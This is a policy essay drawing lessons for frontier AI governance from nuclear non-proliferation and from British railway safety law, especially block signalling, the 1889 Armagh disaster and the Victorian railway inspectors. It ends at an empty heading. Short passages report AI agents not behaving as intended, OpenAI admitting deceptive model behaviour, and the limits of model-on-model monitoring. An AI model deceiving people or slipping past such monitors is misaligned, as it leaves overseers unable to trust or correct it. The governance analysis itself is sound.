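# Lessons from nuclear treaties and early railway rules for governing AI

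## What can the history of another technology teach about AI?

AI governance means setting and enforcing rules for artificial intelligence, including who may build powerful systems, what they must do first, and who checks. People who want rules for advanced AI often point to older technologies that were dangerous when new and that governments later brought under some control, usually nuclear energy and sometimes railways. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) reports that Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, has suggested an overseer like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear material around the world. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, which rejects the comparison, notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has pointed to the same agency and that Bill Gates in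 2019 described both AI and nuclear technology as promising and dangerous. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a former British defence secretary who long thought nuclear war was the worst danger facing humanity argues for a ban on superintelligent AI.

### Some terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them by running training programs over huge quantities of data on specialised chips. Compute means the computing power needed to train and run a model, and the chips that supply it. Kaye's *Britain must shape AI future* reports a speech in which the British technology secretary said that five companies control 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, up from about 60 per cent a year before. Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Inspectors can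 count chips and guards can lock them up, but weights are a file, and anyone who copies it has the model.

Some rules are more binding than others, and discussions of AI often blur the difference. Voluntary promises and statements of principle have no legal force. For example, on 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave a parliamentary committee four principles for AI: human control at every level, openness about risks, independent verification, and AI for good. Companies had no legal duty to follow these principles. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

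A technical standard is a written specification that lets people build, test or describe things in the same way. For example, ISO 22989 defines an "AI system" as an engineered system that produces outputs such as forecasts or decisions for objectives that humans have set. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI in the railway industry, uses this definition. Standards are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them. Australia's government issued a voluntary AI safety standard in August 2024, when the country had no AI-specific law, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Regulating AI*.

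A national law binds people and companies within a state's jurisdiction, and courts enforce it. Many bills never become law. California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, a bill on the largest AI models, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, warning that smaller models outside its scope might prove just as dangerous. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) covers this episode. The European Union's AI Act did become law, and the research institute LawAI describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework designed specifically for AI.

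A treaty comes to bind states in stages. Negotiators adopt a text, and governments sign it to signal that they intend to join. Each state then ratifies it, or formally consents to be bound, often after a vote in its parliament. The treaty enters into force only once it has the ratifications its text requires, which may never happen. Governments signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and 28 years later Vermeer still listed it as signed but without effect. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024, as the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Australian and global AI regulation* notes. Adoption settled the wording but did not by itself bind anyone. The OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI and a UN General Assembly resolution of March 2024, which people sometimes mention alongside the convention, are not treaties.

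### Two histories

Private companies built Britain's early railways, raising their own money and writing their own operating rules. Steam engines had hauled coal on rails since 1804, but the railway era is usually dated from the Stockton and Darlington Railway of 1825, which carried passengers as well as freight over 26 miles. *What can steam trains teach us about progress in AI?* (Ormerod, 2026) puts its average speed at 8 miles an hour. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway followed in 1830, and at its opening the locomotive Rocket killed the politician William Huskisson (Parsons, Rivett and Anderson, *What the first 100 years of the railways can teach us*, 2023). Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, calls the railways of those first decades "unregulated, uncoordinated" and downright dangerous. The state stepped in only later and bit by bit, first appointing inspectors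 and much later making signalling and brakes compulsory.

Scientists discovered fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus with a release of energy, in 1938, and governments took it up almost at once. Within seven years the United States had built and used a bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. International bodies and treaties came after the weapon. The IAEA was founded in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Most states have since agreed under the treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. By Vermeer's count, ten states have acquired them, though dozens could have. One of the ten, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal.

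The history of early railway rules is about a state belatedly regulating companies, while that of nuclear treaties is mostly about states restraining each other. Frontier AI involves some of both, since private firms build it and governments compete over it, which is a reason to study the two histories together.

### What scholars have done with the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language articles and reports, found by searching two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web. Each is mainly about AI risk or governance and draws explicitly on the nuclear domain, which Hatz defines broadly enough to include Cold War strategy. Hatz excluded works that mentioned the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations, and works that only argued for extending existing international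 law to cover particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

Hatz sorts them by the problem that their authors wanted to solve:

- Early development. These studies look at the years from the discovery of fission to the first attempts at control, when physicists could see that a bomb was possible and nobody yet had one.
- International security. Here the material is deterrence, arms races and the denial of key ingredients to rivals, with chips in the place of uranium.
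- International institutions and agreements. The IAEA is the favourite model, and most of the analyses that discuss it also stress its limits.
- Domestic safety regulation. This is a newer group, which borrows from the licensing of nuclear power stations, where an operator has to show that risks stay below a set threshold. Hatz finds it fairly optimistic.

Critics of the analogy say that the two technologies are too different, because AI is general-purpose software and private companies lead its development. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that they don't by themselves rule out the analogy, because the 43 works mostly use the nuclear case for purposes that don't require a close match.

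One way to use the history of another technology is to borrow its concepts. During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked first. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the idea as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power holds back from a bid for dominance through AI because rivals could attack the infrastructure the bid depends on. The borrowed concept makes it easier to say exactly where the two situations differ, whether or not the proposal is sound.

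Another use of history is to learn what fails. Toby Ord's 2022 study of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb, describes how Soviet spies got through its security. Some people have proposed leaving AI safety work until just before very powerful systems arrive. Ord concludes that even with security as tight as the bomb laboratory's, the key ideas would leak, rivals would stay close behind, and whoever was ahead would have hardly any time for safety work.

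Nuclear history also widens the range of options people are willing to discuss. The physicist Niels Bohr seriously proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, and other proposals in the 1940s called for nations to hand over dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. None of this came about, but someone who now suggests an international monopoly over compute can point out that serious people once considered something as drastic.

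Hatz's central finding is that an analogy can be useful without being a template. This seems right for concepts and warnings, but it is less help to somebody drafting a law, who wants to know whether a particular arrangement would work if copied. The review includes only authors who drew on the nuclear case and went on to recommend something, so it tends to miss those who looked at the same history and found nothing to use. That makes it better evidence of how scholars use the analogy than of how often its lessons are correct. Hatz also cites Ord's caution that nobody can rerun the Cold War without the Non-Proliferation Treaty to see what would have changed, and a caution from Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the early plans for international control, that theirs is only one case.

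### The railway comparison has to start from railway history

There seems to be no comparable review for the railways, and little research to include in one. Vermeer chose four precedents for AI (nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering), chiefly because influential people were already proposing to copy how societies had governed them. He did not include railways, and *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024) covers commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet. Research on railways and AI is often about using AI on trains, as in *Insights from Railway Professionals* (2025), an interview study with drivers and other rail staff.

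The rest are mostly essays, and several are not about safety. List (2026), in *Railway Mania As A Cautionary Tale*, compares the rush to build data centres with the railway investment boom of the 1840s. Ormerod writes about the pace of technical progress. Two essays that do discuss safety rules disagree about how soon they came. In *AI is the new iron road*, a writer of railway books says that regulation and monitoring came "quite soon". In Freewheeling's *We've Seen This Before*, a transport consultant says that the companies started 70 years late, and that Parliament acted only after a crash at Armagh killed 88 people in 1889. Each is partly right, since inspectors came early and compulsory signalling came late, but a reader of either essay alone would draw the wrong lesson about timing.

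Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* bases its policy argument on a similar error. It urges governments to regulate the effects of AI rather than the technology itself, arguing that "we didn't regulate the railroad tracks and switches" but only matters such as rates and worker safety. In Britain, however, the law that followed the Armagh rail disaster did regulate switches, along with signals and brakes.

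Some scholarly work does draw on railway history. Parsons and colleagues, who work on safety engineering, draw lessons for self-driving vehicles from early British railway accidents. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) treats the railroad commission that Massachusetts set up in 1869, staffed by specialists who could read the industry's own statistics and accounts, as an ancestor of expert regulation. Neither work examines block signalling or track gauge as a model for frontier AI, so anyone making that comparison has to work directly from railway history.

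### Four questions for any precedent

A safety institution is a lasting rule, body or procedure that reduces harm from a technology. Anyone who wants to copy one for AI first needs to know what problem it solved, how it solved it, under what conditions it worked, and whether AI meets those conditions.

The first two questions are needed because proposals tend to name an institution without explaining what it would do. "An IAEA for AI" could mean a body that sets standards, does research or sends inspectors. Asking for the mechanism also guards against crediting an institution with improvements that merely came after it. Comparisons are most likely to fail on the last question. Knowing which condition is missing helps, because another arrangement can sometimes supply it.

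In 1894, fire insurers in the United States funded Underwriters Laboratories because no one else was checking which new electrical devices were a fire risk, as Neely recounts in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (2026). Buyers could not tell safe devices from dangerous ones, so the laboratory, which was independent of the manufacturers, tested samples and reported which ones passed.

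At least three conditions made this work. Someone other than the manufacturer paid when a device failed, and paid often enough to know what bad wiring cost. The laboratory could reproduce the danger by overloading a wire and watching it. The devices sold in shops were the same as those the laboratory tested.

AI meets the last of these conditions better than electrical goods did, because copies of a model's weights are identical until the developer updates the model or a user alters it. It does worse on the bench test. Testers can check for known dangers, but David Manheim and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, stress that AI models show new capabilities and that people find new ways to misuse them, so a test designed in advance may miss an important danger. The insurer's condition holds only for ordinary losses. An insurer could learn to price the mistakes of an AI system that handles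 invoices, since there will be plenty of them, but there is no record of claims from which to set a premium for the rare and very large harms that worry people most about frontier AI. The precedent is therefore a fair argument for independent testing for known, repeatable faults, perhaps funded by insurers. It fails on the fourth question for catastrophic risks, because AI does not meet the conditions about who pays and what to test for.

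## Why did block signalling take half a century to become compulsory?

In 1889 the British Parliament passed a law to make three safety devices compulsory on passenger railways. The block system keeps trains apart, interlocking prevents signals and track switches from conflicting, and the continuous automatic brake stops a train if its carriages separate. Railwaymen called them "lock, block and brake". None was new, and the block system had been described in print in 1842. Freewheeling cites the law as proof that a powerful industry will not regulate itself. Whether the law proves this depends on what the devices did, why the companies resisted a law requiring them, and why Parliament then passed one in eleven weeks.

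### Keeping trains apart by the clock

Trains are hard to stop because smooth steel wheels grip steel rails poorly. *Is Lawrence Lessig's concept of "code v law" anticipated by the development*, an essay that compares railway signalling with a legal scholar's ideas about regulating the internet, notes that a mid-Victorian train running at 30 miles an hour might need more than a kilometre to stop. A driver on a curve or in fog can't see that far, so someone has to warn him of an obstruction before it comes into view.

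Early railways relied on time-interval working. After a train left a station, staff held the next one back for five minutes. For the next five minutes, they let a train leave but warned its driver to run slowly and watch for the train ahead. After ten minutes, they gave an all-clear, and the driver could run at full speed.

At 30 miles an hour a train covers half a mile a minute, so a train sent five minutes after another is 2.5 miles behind it. That is plenty of room while both keep the same speed. But if the first train slows to 20 miles an hour, the second closes the gap in 15 minutes. If the first stops, the second reaches it in five, and nothing warns its driver. The station staff know when the first train left but not where it is now.

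The only protection for a stopped train was its guard, who had to go back along the track with flags and small explosive charges that went off under the wheels of an approaching train. Walking at 4 miles an hour, he would cover about 540 metres in five minutes, roughly half the distance the approaching train might need to stop.

In October 1853 an express from Cork broke down near Straffan, in County Kildare, and a goods train ran into the back of it, killing 18 people. A book published afterwards advised passengers to get out whenever their train stopped between stations and wait beside the track until it was ready to leave.

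### How the block system works

The block system replaces the time interval between trains with a space interval. It divides the line into sections, and no train may enter a section until the one before has left it. The people at each end of a section need to communicate faster than a train can travel, which the electric telegraph allowed them to do.

The essay on signalling explains the developed form of the system with a train going from Carnoustie to Arbroath, on the east coast of Scotland:

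1. The signalman at Carnoustie taps out a coded bell message that asks whether the line is clear.
2. If the section is empty, and so are the first 400 metres beyond Arbroath's first signal, the signaller at Arbroath repeats the message back and turns an instrument to "line clear". A dial at Carnoustie shows the same words.
3. The Carnoustie signalman clears his signal. As the train passes he sends another bell message, and Arbroath turns the instrument to "train on line".
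4. When the train arrives, the Arbroath signaller looks for the red lamp on its last vehicle, which proves that the train has left no carriages behind. She then sends "train out of section" and turns the instrument back to "normal", which releases the section for the next train.

The most important change under the block system is that a train waits when nobody knows whether the line is clear. It goes only once someone has confirmed that the line is empty, whereas under time-interval working it goes unless someone has heard of trouble. A breakdown between stations therefore delays the trains behind it instead of putting them on course for a collision.

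In its simplest form, block signalling was only a rule, and a careless signaller could clear a signal without asking the next box. Engineers later added an electrically controlled bolt that locks the signal lever until "line clear" arrives from the next box, and locks it again after one train. Another lock stops a signaller from offering "line clear" while their own signal is still open behind the previous train. The essay's main argument is that railway safety improved as mechanisms like these replaced written rules.

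### Interlocking and the automatic brake

Block working doesn't deal with junctions, where a signalman controls both the signals and the points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. He could set the points for a branch line and then clear the signal for a train on the main line, or clear two trains onto paths that cross. Interlocking makes both mistakes physically impossible. Sliding bars connect the levers in the signal box, so that pulling one lever blocks every lever that would conflict with it. John Saxby patented an early form in 1856.

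The brake is meant to stop a train that breaks in two. For decades most trains had brakes only on the engine and on one or two vans, where guards screwed them down by hand. A continuous brake works on every carriage, and the driver controls it through a pipe that runs the length of the train. In the simple vacuum version, the driver sucks air out of the pipe to put the brakes on. If a coupling breaks, air rushes into the pipe and the brakes come off, just when they are needed to stop the loose carriages. In an automatic brake, the vacuum (or compressed air, in a rival design) instead holds the brakes off, so a broken pipe puts them on along the whole train.

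### From the first telegraph to the 1880s

William Cooke and Charles Wheatstone patented their telegraph in 1837 and tried it that year on the London and Birmingham Railway, which turned it down. The Great Western Railway ran a telegraph along part of its line soon afterwards. These early telegraphs carried messages about trains but did not control their movement. In 1842 Cooke published a scheme for dividing a railway into sections and using the telegraph to decide when a train could enter each one, and railways began to use the telegraph for signalling in 1844. The block system was therefore in use 45 years before the law required it. The law required interlocking 33 years after Saxby's patent, and the automatic brake less than 20 years after it came into use in the 1870s.

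Part of the delay was justified because the early equipment was not very good. On 25 August 1861, trains collided in Clayton Tunnel, north of Brighton, even though it had a telegraph. The railway company separated its trains by time interval, but gave the tunnel, which is more than a mile long, extra protection by putting a signalman with a telegraph at each end. That morning three trains left Brighton within seven minutes.

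The first train passed into the tunnel, and the signal behind it, which should have gone to danger by itself, stuck at clear. The second train came past before the signalman, Henry Killick, could reset it. Killick waved a red flag but did not know whether the driver had seen it, so he telegraphed to the far end to ask if the tunnel was clear. His colleague there had just watched the first train come out, and answered that it was. Killick thought he meant the second train and waved the third one in, but the second train's driver had seen the flag, stopped inside the tunnel and begun to back out to find out what was wrong.

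Parsons and colleagues count 23 dead and blame confusion over signalling. The telegraph worked, but the messages did not identify the train they referred to, and the second train had entered without permission. Killick was also on a 24-hour shift. The accident is a fair argument against a half-built block system, but the company told the government that working the line by telegraph might increase the danger, because it would take responsibility away from drivers.

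A proper block system could also fail. On 21 January 1876, in a snowstorm at Abbots Ripton, north of Huntingdon, signalmen set their signals to danger to protect a coal train that was clearing the way for an express from Scotland, but snow and ice had jammed the signal arms in the clear position. The express ran into the coal train, and another express then ran into the wreckage. Thirteen people died. Signals on that line normally stood at clear, so when one froze in place, drivers took it as permission to go on. Afterwards the company redesigned its signal arms, and British railways came to keep signals at danger unless a train had permission to pass.

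By the time Parliament made block signalling compulsory, railways had been trying it out for decades and had discovered some of its faults only through fatal accidents.

From 1873 companies had to report to the government how much of their network had block working and interlocking, and from 1878 how many of their trains had continuous brakes. By the late 1880s the main lines of Great Britain mostly used the block system. The government gave Parliament exact figures for brakes in June 1889. In England 60 per cent of passenger vehicles had automatic continuous brakes, 22 per cent had continuous brakes that were not automatic, and 18 per cent had none. In Scotland 40 per cent had no continuous brake. Ireland had only one engine and six vehicles with automatic brakes.

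### The case against compulsion

The companies' first objection was cost. Every block section needed a signal box, instruments and men to staff it. Most companies also objected that the block system would keep them from running enough trains to meet demand, but this was true only if the sections were long. A five-minute interval between trains allows at most 12 trains an hour. A train at 30 miles an hour clears a two-mile section in four minutes, so block working also allows 12 trains an hour if exchanging messages takes a minute. A company that needed more capacity could build more signal boxes, so this objection also came down to cost.

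Another objection was that safety devices would make staff careless, because drivers who trusted the signals would stop keeping their own lookout. Clayton Tunnel is poor evidence for this, since the driver of the second train was watchful. He saw a flag and stopped at once, which left his train standing in the tunnel when the third train came. Vigilance also does little to help a driver who needs a kilometre to stop but can see only a few hundred metres ahead.

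The companies were right that block working would move responsibility from drivers to signalmen, whose lapses could then be fatal. On Christmas Eve 1910 Alfred Sutton, a conscientious signalman with 26 years' experience, forgot that he had two engines waiting on the main line at Hawes Junction, in the Yorkshire hills, and cleared the signals for the night express to Glasgow. Twelve people died in the collision. Freewheeling blames the companies' late start with lock, block and brake, but the line had block signalling by then, and the basic system could not catch Sutton's mistake. Still, this collision happened only because an experienced signalman forgot the engines, whereas under time-interval working a train breaking down was enough to cause one.

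The most serious argument against compulsion was that it could weaken the companies' incentive to make improvements on their own. A parliamentary committee rejected compulsion in 1873 because companies might "rest content with fulfilling the requirements of the law" and spend less on improvements that the law did not mention. It wanted railway managers to introduce the improvements. After the Tay Bridge in Scotland collapsed under a train in 1879, critics complained that a government inspector had passed the bridge as safe. The reply, on similar reasoning, was that the engineer who designed a structure would no longer feel fully answerable for it if officials vouched for it.

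*Is Lawrence Lessig's concept of "code v law" anticipated by the development* points to an unstated assumption here, that passengers would avoid dangerous lines or that managers would see that safety cost less than wreckage and compensation. Neither pressure was strong. Many towns had only one railway, and passengers could not tell how the company spaced its trains.

Some companies voluntarily fitted good equipment early. But after a crash at Wennington Junction in Lancashire in 1880, a government inspector wrote that officials had been asking for more braking power for over 20 years, that most of the principal companies had resisted, and that some were still doing nothing. Inspectors could delay the opening of a new line but could not order changes to an existing one.

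Companies kept improving their signalling after the law set a minimum. In 1890 a signalman at Norton Fitzwarren, in Somerset, forgot a goods train he had moved onto the wrong line, and ten people died. The inspector suggested a device that fits on a signal lever to remind the signalman that a train is waiting, and companies widely adopted it without any new law. After a collision at Welwyn Garden City in 1935, engineers devised a lock that stops a signaller from accepting a second train until the first has passed over an electrical detector. These improvements count against the committee's prediction, though they followed accidents and so don't show that companies were quick to go beyond the law.

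### Armagh

On 12 June 1889 a Sunday school in Armagh, in the north of Ireland, took about 940 people on a day trip to the seaside. The driver had instructions for a train of 13 vehicles, but the station master had more passengers than he expected and sent out 15. The line climbed steeply from the station. The driver had never driven it before, and the train stalled about 200 yards from the top.

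An ordinary passenger train was due to follow 20 minutes later and could have pushed the excursion train over the summit. James Elliott, the company official in charge, decided instead to split the excursion train. The engine would take the front five vehicles to the next station and come back for the other ten.

The train had the simple vacuum brake, so once the crew uncoupled the two halves, the only things holding the ten rear vehicles were a hand brake in the last van and some stones that the guards had put under the wheels. As the driver started off, the front half rolled back a foot or so and bumped the rear half. The vehicles pushed one another over the stones, the hand brake gave way, and the carriages ran back down the hill. The guard and two passengers tried to tighten the brake but couldn't.

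The railway kept trains apart by time, and the required 20 minutes had passed. Nobody at Armagh could know that the line was blocked, so the ordinary train had left on time. Its driver saw the carriages coming about 500 yards away and had slowed from 25 miles an hour to 5 by the time they hit his train. The inspector thought the carriages were travelling at about 40 miles an hour. The usual count is 80 dead and 260 injured, about a third of them children. Some accounts, including Freewheeling's, give 88 or 89 dead.

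Major-General Hutchinson, the inspector who investigated, found plenty of human error. Elliott had broken the company's rules, and a trial on the same hill showed that the hand brake, properly applied, could have held ten carriages even after a bump. But Hutchinson concluded that an automatic brake would almost certainly have prevented the disaster, because it would have gone on by itself when the crew divided the train, regardless of the mistakes people made that morning.

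He had told the same company this in 1878, after one of its trains came apart and the two parts collided. His report pointed out that an automatic brake would have prevented the collision. The company said then that it was only trying out the simple vacuum brake, but it was still using that brake 11 years later.

### Eleven weeks to a law

Six days after the accident, members of Parliament questioned Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the minister responsible for railways. He promised a bill to make automatic brakes compulsory if the inspector, Hutchinson, found that they would have prevented the collision. Hutchinson signed his report on 8 July.

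The government was short of parliamentary time and had promised to bring in nothing else controversial. Its first bill also required better couplings, so that railwaymen would no longer have to step between wagons to join them. Opposition to this requirement endangered the rest of the bill, so the government withdrew it and introduced a narrower one, which disappointed some Liberals who had wanted more protection for workers. Another Liberal, Sir John Brunner, objected that officials should not decide which brakes were proper and that passengers would be safer if Parliament left this to the people who understood it. The Regulation of Railways Act became law on 30 August, 79 days after the accident.

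The Act gave the government power to order the block system, interlocking and automatic brakes on passenger lines and set deadlines. It partly met Brunner's objection by specifying what a brake had to do, such as apply itself if the connection failed, while leaving the design open. British companies continued to use both vacuum and compressed-air brakes.

Interlocking had nothing to do with the Armagh accident. Block working would have kept the second train in the station, though the runaway carriages would still have been heading towards it. The Act included both because Parliament adopted the list of three devices that inspectors had been recommending for years. Nobody had to invent or test anything that summer. Companies that had already paid for the equipment presumably also had little reason to defend competitors that had not.

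The Armagh disaster completed a change that was well under way in England, but came closer to starting one in Ireland. The company that ran the train used the block system on only 23 of its 518 miles of line. Both places needed the law because the companies furthest behind showed little sign of catching up by themselves.

### Did the law save lives?

Between 1884 and 1889, three accidents alone killed 129 people: 24 at Penistone in Yorkshire, 25 at Hexthorpe near Doncaster, and 80 at Armagh. At Penistone, an axle broke and the simple vacuum brake failed as the train came apart. No accident in the 1890s killed nearly as many people as Armagh, and in 1901 no passenger died in a train accident. The number of passenger journeys rose from about 800 million in 1890 to more than 1.1 billion in 1900, so the risk per journey fell faster than the number of deaths.

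Freewheeling wrongly describes 1901 as the first year without a railway death. Hundreds of railway workers died that year, some while coupling wagons, the danger that the government had dropped from its bill.

The law was not the only reason passenger safety improved. The devices had been spreading for decades and would have gone on spreading without it. 1889 was also an unusually bad year, so later years would probably have looked better in comparison whatever Parliament did. Steel rails replaced iron ones, which broke more often. Staff also became less exhausted. In March 1888 the company that ran the Armagh train had 208 drivers and firemen, and the records show 693 occasions that month when one of them worked 14 hours or more. In 1893 Parliament gave the government power to act against excessive hours.

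The best evidence for the law concerns one kind of accident. The railway historian Jack Simmons found that serious accidents caused by inadequate braking ceased in Britain once the companies had complied. Better rails or shorter shifts would not easily explain why those accidents in particular ended. Other kinds continued. In 1915, at Quintinshill near the Scottish border, signalmen forgot a train standing outside their own signal box, and more than 200 people died, even though the line had both block signalling and interlocking.

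### What would an AI law make companies install?

After Armagh, Hicks Beach could name the device that would have prevented the disaster and point to companies that used it every day. A minister who wanted to act as quickly after an AI disaster would also need a known safeguard, already in use, to make compulsory.

In late November 2026 the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, wrote to the prime minister about this. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) says that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors also believe, with great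 uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

Three days after the date of the letter, the AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which states that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, will always behave as intended. It adds that recent incidents, one of them during the institute's own testing, show that they sometimes don't. Companies that sell these systems have made similar admissions, though they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026) quotes an announcement in which OpenAI said the industry had not solved alignment (getting models to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for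 much longer".

Monitoring is probably the closest thing AI has to block signalling. Typically, one frontier model reads another's actions and its written reasoning about its plans, to stop it before it does harm. As with the block system, a second party checks before something dangerous goes ahead. But the Arbroath signaller was looking for a lamp that showed whether any carriages were missing, which a train could not hide. A monitor has to judge whether a complicated series of actions is harmful, and it is usually the same general kind of model, with no guarantee that it is reliable itself. The institute's tests also suggest that several of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening.

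Railway engineers could also work out how much more protection a faster train would need. By modern British figures for level track, a train needs up to 1,218 metres to stop from 70 miles an hour and 2,041 metres from 100, and engineers place the signals accordingly. No such calculation exists for AI. A technique that works on this year's models may or may not work on next year's, and according to the letter's warning about more capable systems, nobody has good evidence either way.

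Parliament would probably have been right to require signalling in the 1870s even though it was unreliable too. This is a reasonable argument for making AI companies use the best monitoring they have and improve it as they learn, but it is stronger for ordinary failures than for catastrophic ones. Railways discovered the faults in their signals through accidents that killed dozens of people at a time, and no one would choose to learn about the most dangerous AI systems that way.

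A law can also reduce danger before a remedy exists, by limiting what people do until then. A Victorian railway that couldn't afford the telegraph could still have sent its trains out 20 minutes apart instead of ten, by running fewer of them. For AI, this might mean training more powerful models more slowly, or keeping agents away from systems where a mistake would do great damage. Parliament could pass such rules quickly, but companies would have much more reason to fight them than the English railways had in 1889, because they would be giving up business, not just buying equipment that most of their competitors already had.

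The British government's AI proposals so far describe the result it wants. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) defines Burnham's principle of human control as AI doing what people want and people being able to step in when it goes wrong. The 1889 Act had a similar aim for trains, but it could also list the equipment needed to achieve it.

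## What did railway inspectors achieve before they could give orders?

From 1840 until the Armagh disaster led to the 1889 Act, Britain's main railway safety institution was a small group of army engineers, usually three or four at a time. They inspected new lines, investigated accidents and published what they found. They could not make a company change anything on a line that was already open. The outsiders who now examine frontier AI companies do much of the same work with even less legal power.

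### Three Acts

The Railway Regulation Act 1840 required companies to give the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, a month's notice before opening a line. They also had to report accidents that injured people. The Board could appoint inspectors with the right to enter any railway at reasonable times and examine its track, buildings, engines and carriages. Nobody could become an inspector within a year of being a director or officer of a railway company.

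At first, a company that had given notice could open its line regardless of the inspector's opinion. In 1842, Parliament let the Board postpone an opening if an inspector found that it would endanger the public because the works were incomplete or the company was not equipped to run the line. The postponement lasted until the company fixed the problems. This was a strong power because a company with a finished but unopened line had spent its investors' money and was earning nothing. New lines therefore tended to open with the best safety arrangements of their day, as *Is Lawrence Lessig's concept of "code v law" anticipated* points out, but older lines could keep whatever they had.

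Inspectors investigated serious accidents from the beginning, but for 30 years they depended on the companies' cooperation for much of their evidence. An Act of 1871 let them summon railway staff and made it an offence to stay away or refuse to answer. It also required the Board to publish the inspectors' reports.

The inspectors came from the Royal Engineers, largely because almost everyone else who understood railways worked for a railway company. Army officers knew about bridges and earthworks, and the state paid them. Railway engineers complained, correctly, that these officers had never run a railway.

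### From the wreck to the published report

After a serious accident, the railway company notified the Board of Trade, which sent an inspector. He examined the track, the signals and the wreckage, and questioned the staff who had been on duty. Sometimes he repeated the event under controlled conditions, as Hutchinson did with the hand brake at Armagh. His report, typically 5 to 20 pages long, described the accident, set out the evidence, explained the cause and recommended changes. Hutchinson signed the Armagh report 26 days after the crash.

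Inspectors investigated accidents to find their causes, and courts could not use what witnesses told them. Coroners held separate inquests on the dead, where juries often blamed the railwayman closest to the accident. After a collision at Brockley Whins, near Newcastle, a coroner's jury criticised a man for something that was part of his duty. The inspector, Colonel Yolland, wrote that inquests were "singularly ill calculated to ascertain the real causes of railway accidents". He added that inquests sometimes helped companies hide their mismanagement.

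Yolland's complaint explains much of the inspectors' purpose. A company could dismiss a signalman and announce that it had dealt with the problem. This was harder once an engineer had published a report explaining that the mistake was easy to make and that a known device would have caught it.

### The fear of taking over responsibility

The Board of Trade did not want to give orders. The parliamentary committee of 1873 worried that compulsion would make companies lazy, and officials also worried that whoever approves a design shares the blame when it fails.

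The Tay Bridge showed how this could happen. Hutchinson spent three days inspecting it in February 1878, ran heavy engines across it and passed it for trains at up to 25 miles an hour. He also wrote that he would like to come back and watch a train cross in a high wind. He had not returned to do so when the bridge fell in a gale in December 1879, killing everyone on the train crossing it. Afterwards a defender of the existing system warned against "the unreal and delusive responsibility of a public office".

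This argument works well for bridges, because an inspector could not match years of design work in three days. It is much weaker for brakes, because an official needs no special insight to check whether a train has a brake that comes on automatically when the carriages separate, and requiring one does not make him responsible for how the company builds it.

Approving a frontier AI model is more like approving the bridge. An evaluator has little time to examine a very complicated object that other people made, and may not think of the condition under which it fails. A company could then cite the approval after an accident. But a rule that companies must keep records of what their agents do, or report serious incidents within days, is more like the rule about brakes. The old fear of responsibility is no reason to avoid such rules.

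### Twelve years of asking for a brake

In August 1877 the Board of Trade sent the railway companies a non-binding circular on continuous brakes. The Board asked for a brake that acted at once, worked on every vehicle and applied itself in an accident, that drivers and guards could both apply, and that crews used every day.

The Manchester, Sheffield and Lincolnshire Railway, for example, kept the simple vacuum brake. After that brake failed at Penistone in July 1884, the investigator, Major Marindin, again pressed for automatic brakes. In September 1887, another of the company's trains with the same brake ran into a train that had stopped at Hexthorpe for ticket collection. Prosecutors charged the driver and fireman with manslaughter. The Lord Chief Justice told the jury that the company was seriously to blame for using a brake it knew to be inadequate, and the jury acquitted both men. The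 company started to change its brakes only after the trial. When Parliament made automatic brakes compulsory in 1889, the Act's requirements closely followed the 1877 circular.

Most of the progress arguably came without compulsion. By 1889 automatic brakes and the block system were already common in England, and inspectors had recommended both for years. Every company could also learn from the inspectors' reports what had gone wrong on other companies' lines. Companies quickly adopted cheap suggestions, such as the reminder for signal levers after the Norton Fitzwarren accident.

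But the companies that held out were the ones whose passengers most needed protection. The trains in the accidents at Penistone, Hexthorpe and Armagh all had the brake that the Board had advised against. An automatic brake would almost certainly have saved those who died at Armagh, though not everyone who died in the other two accidents, since a broken axle or a missed signal is dangerous with any brake. The inspectors' weak powers let preventable deaths continue. Publicity persuaded companies that were already half willing, and it built the record that let Parliament act within weeks when it finally wanted to.

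Partial adoption of safety measures also helps less with AI than it did with railway brakes. Each railway company that fitted better brakes made its own passengers safer, whatever other companies did. If the worst accident with frontier AI could harm people everywhere, persuading all but one company would not remove the danger.

### An accident inquiry inside OpenAI

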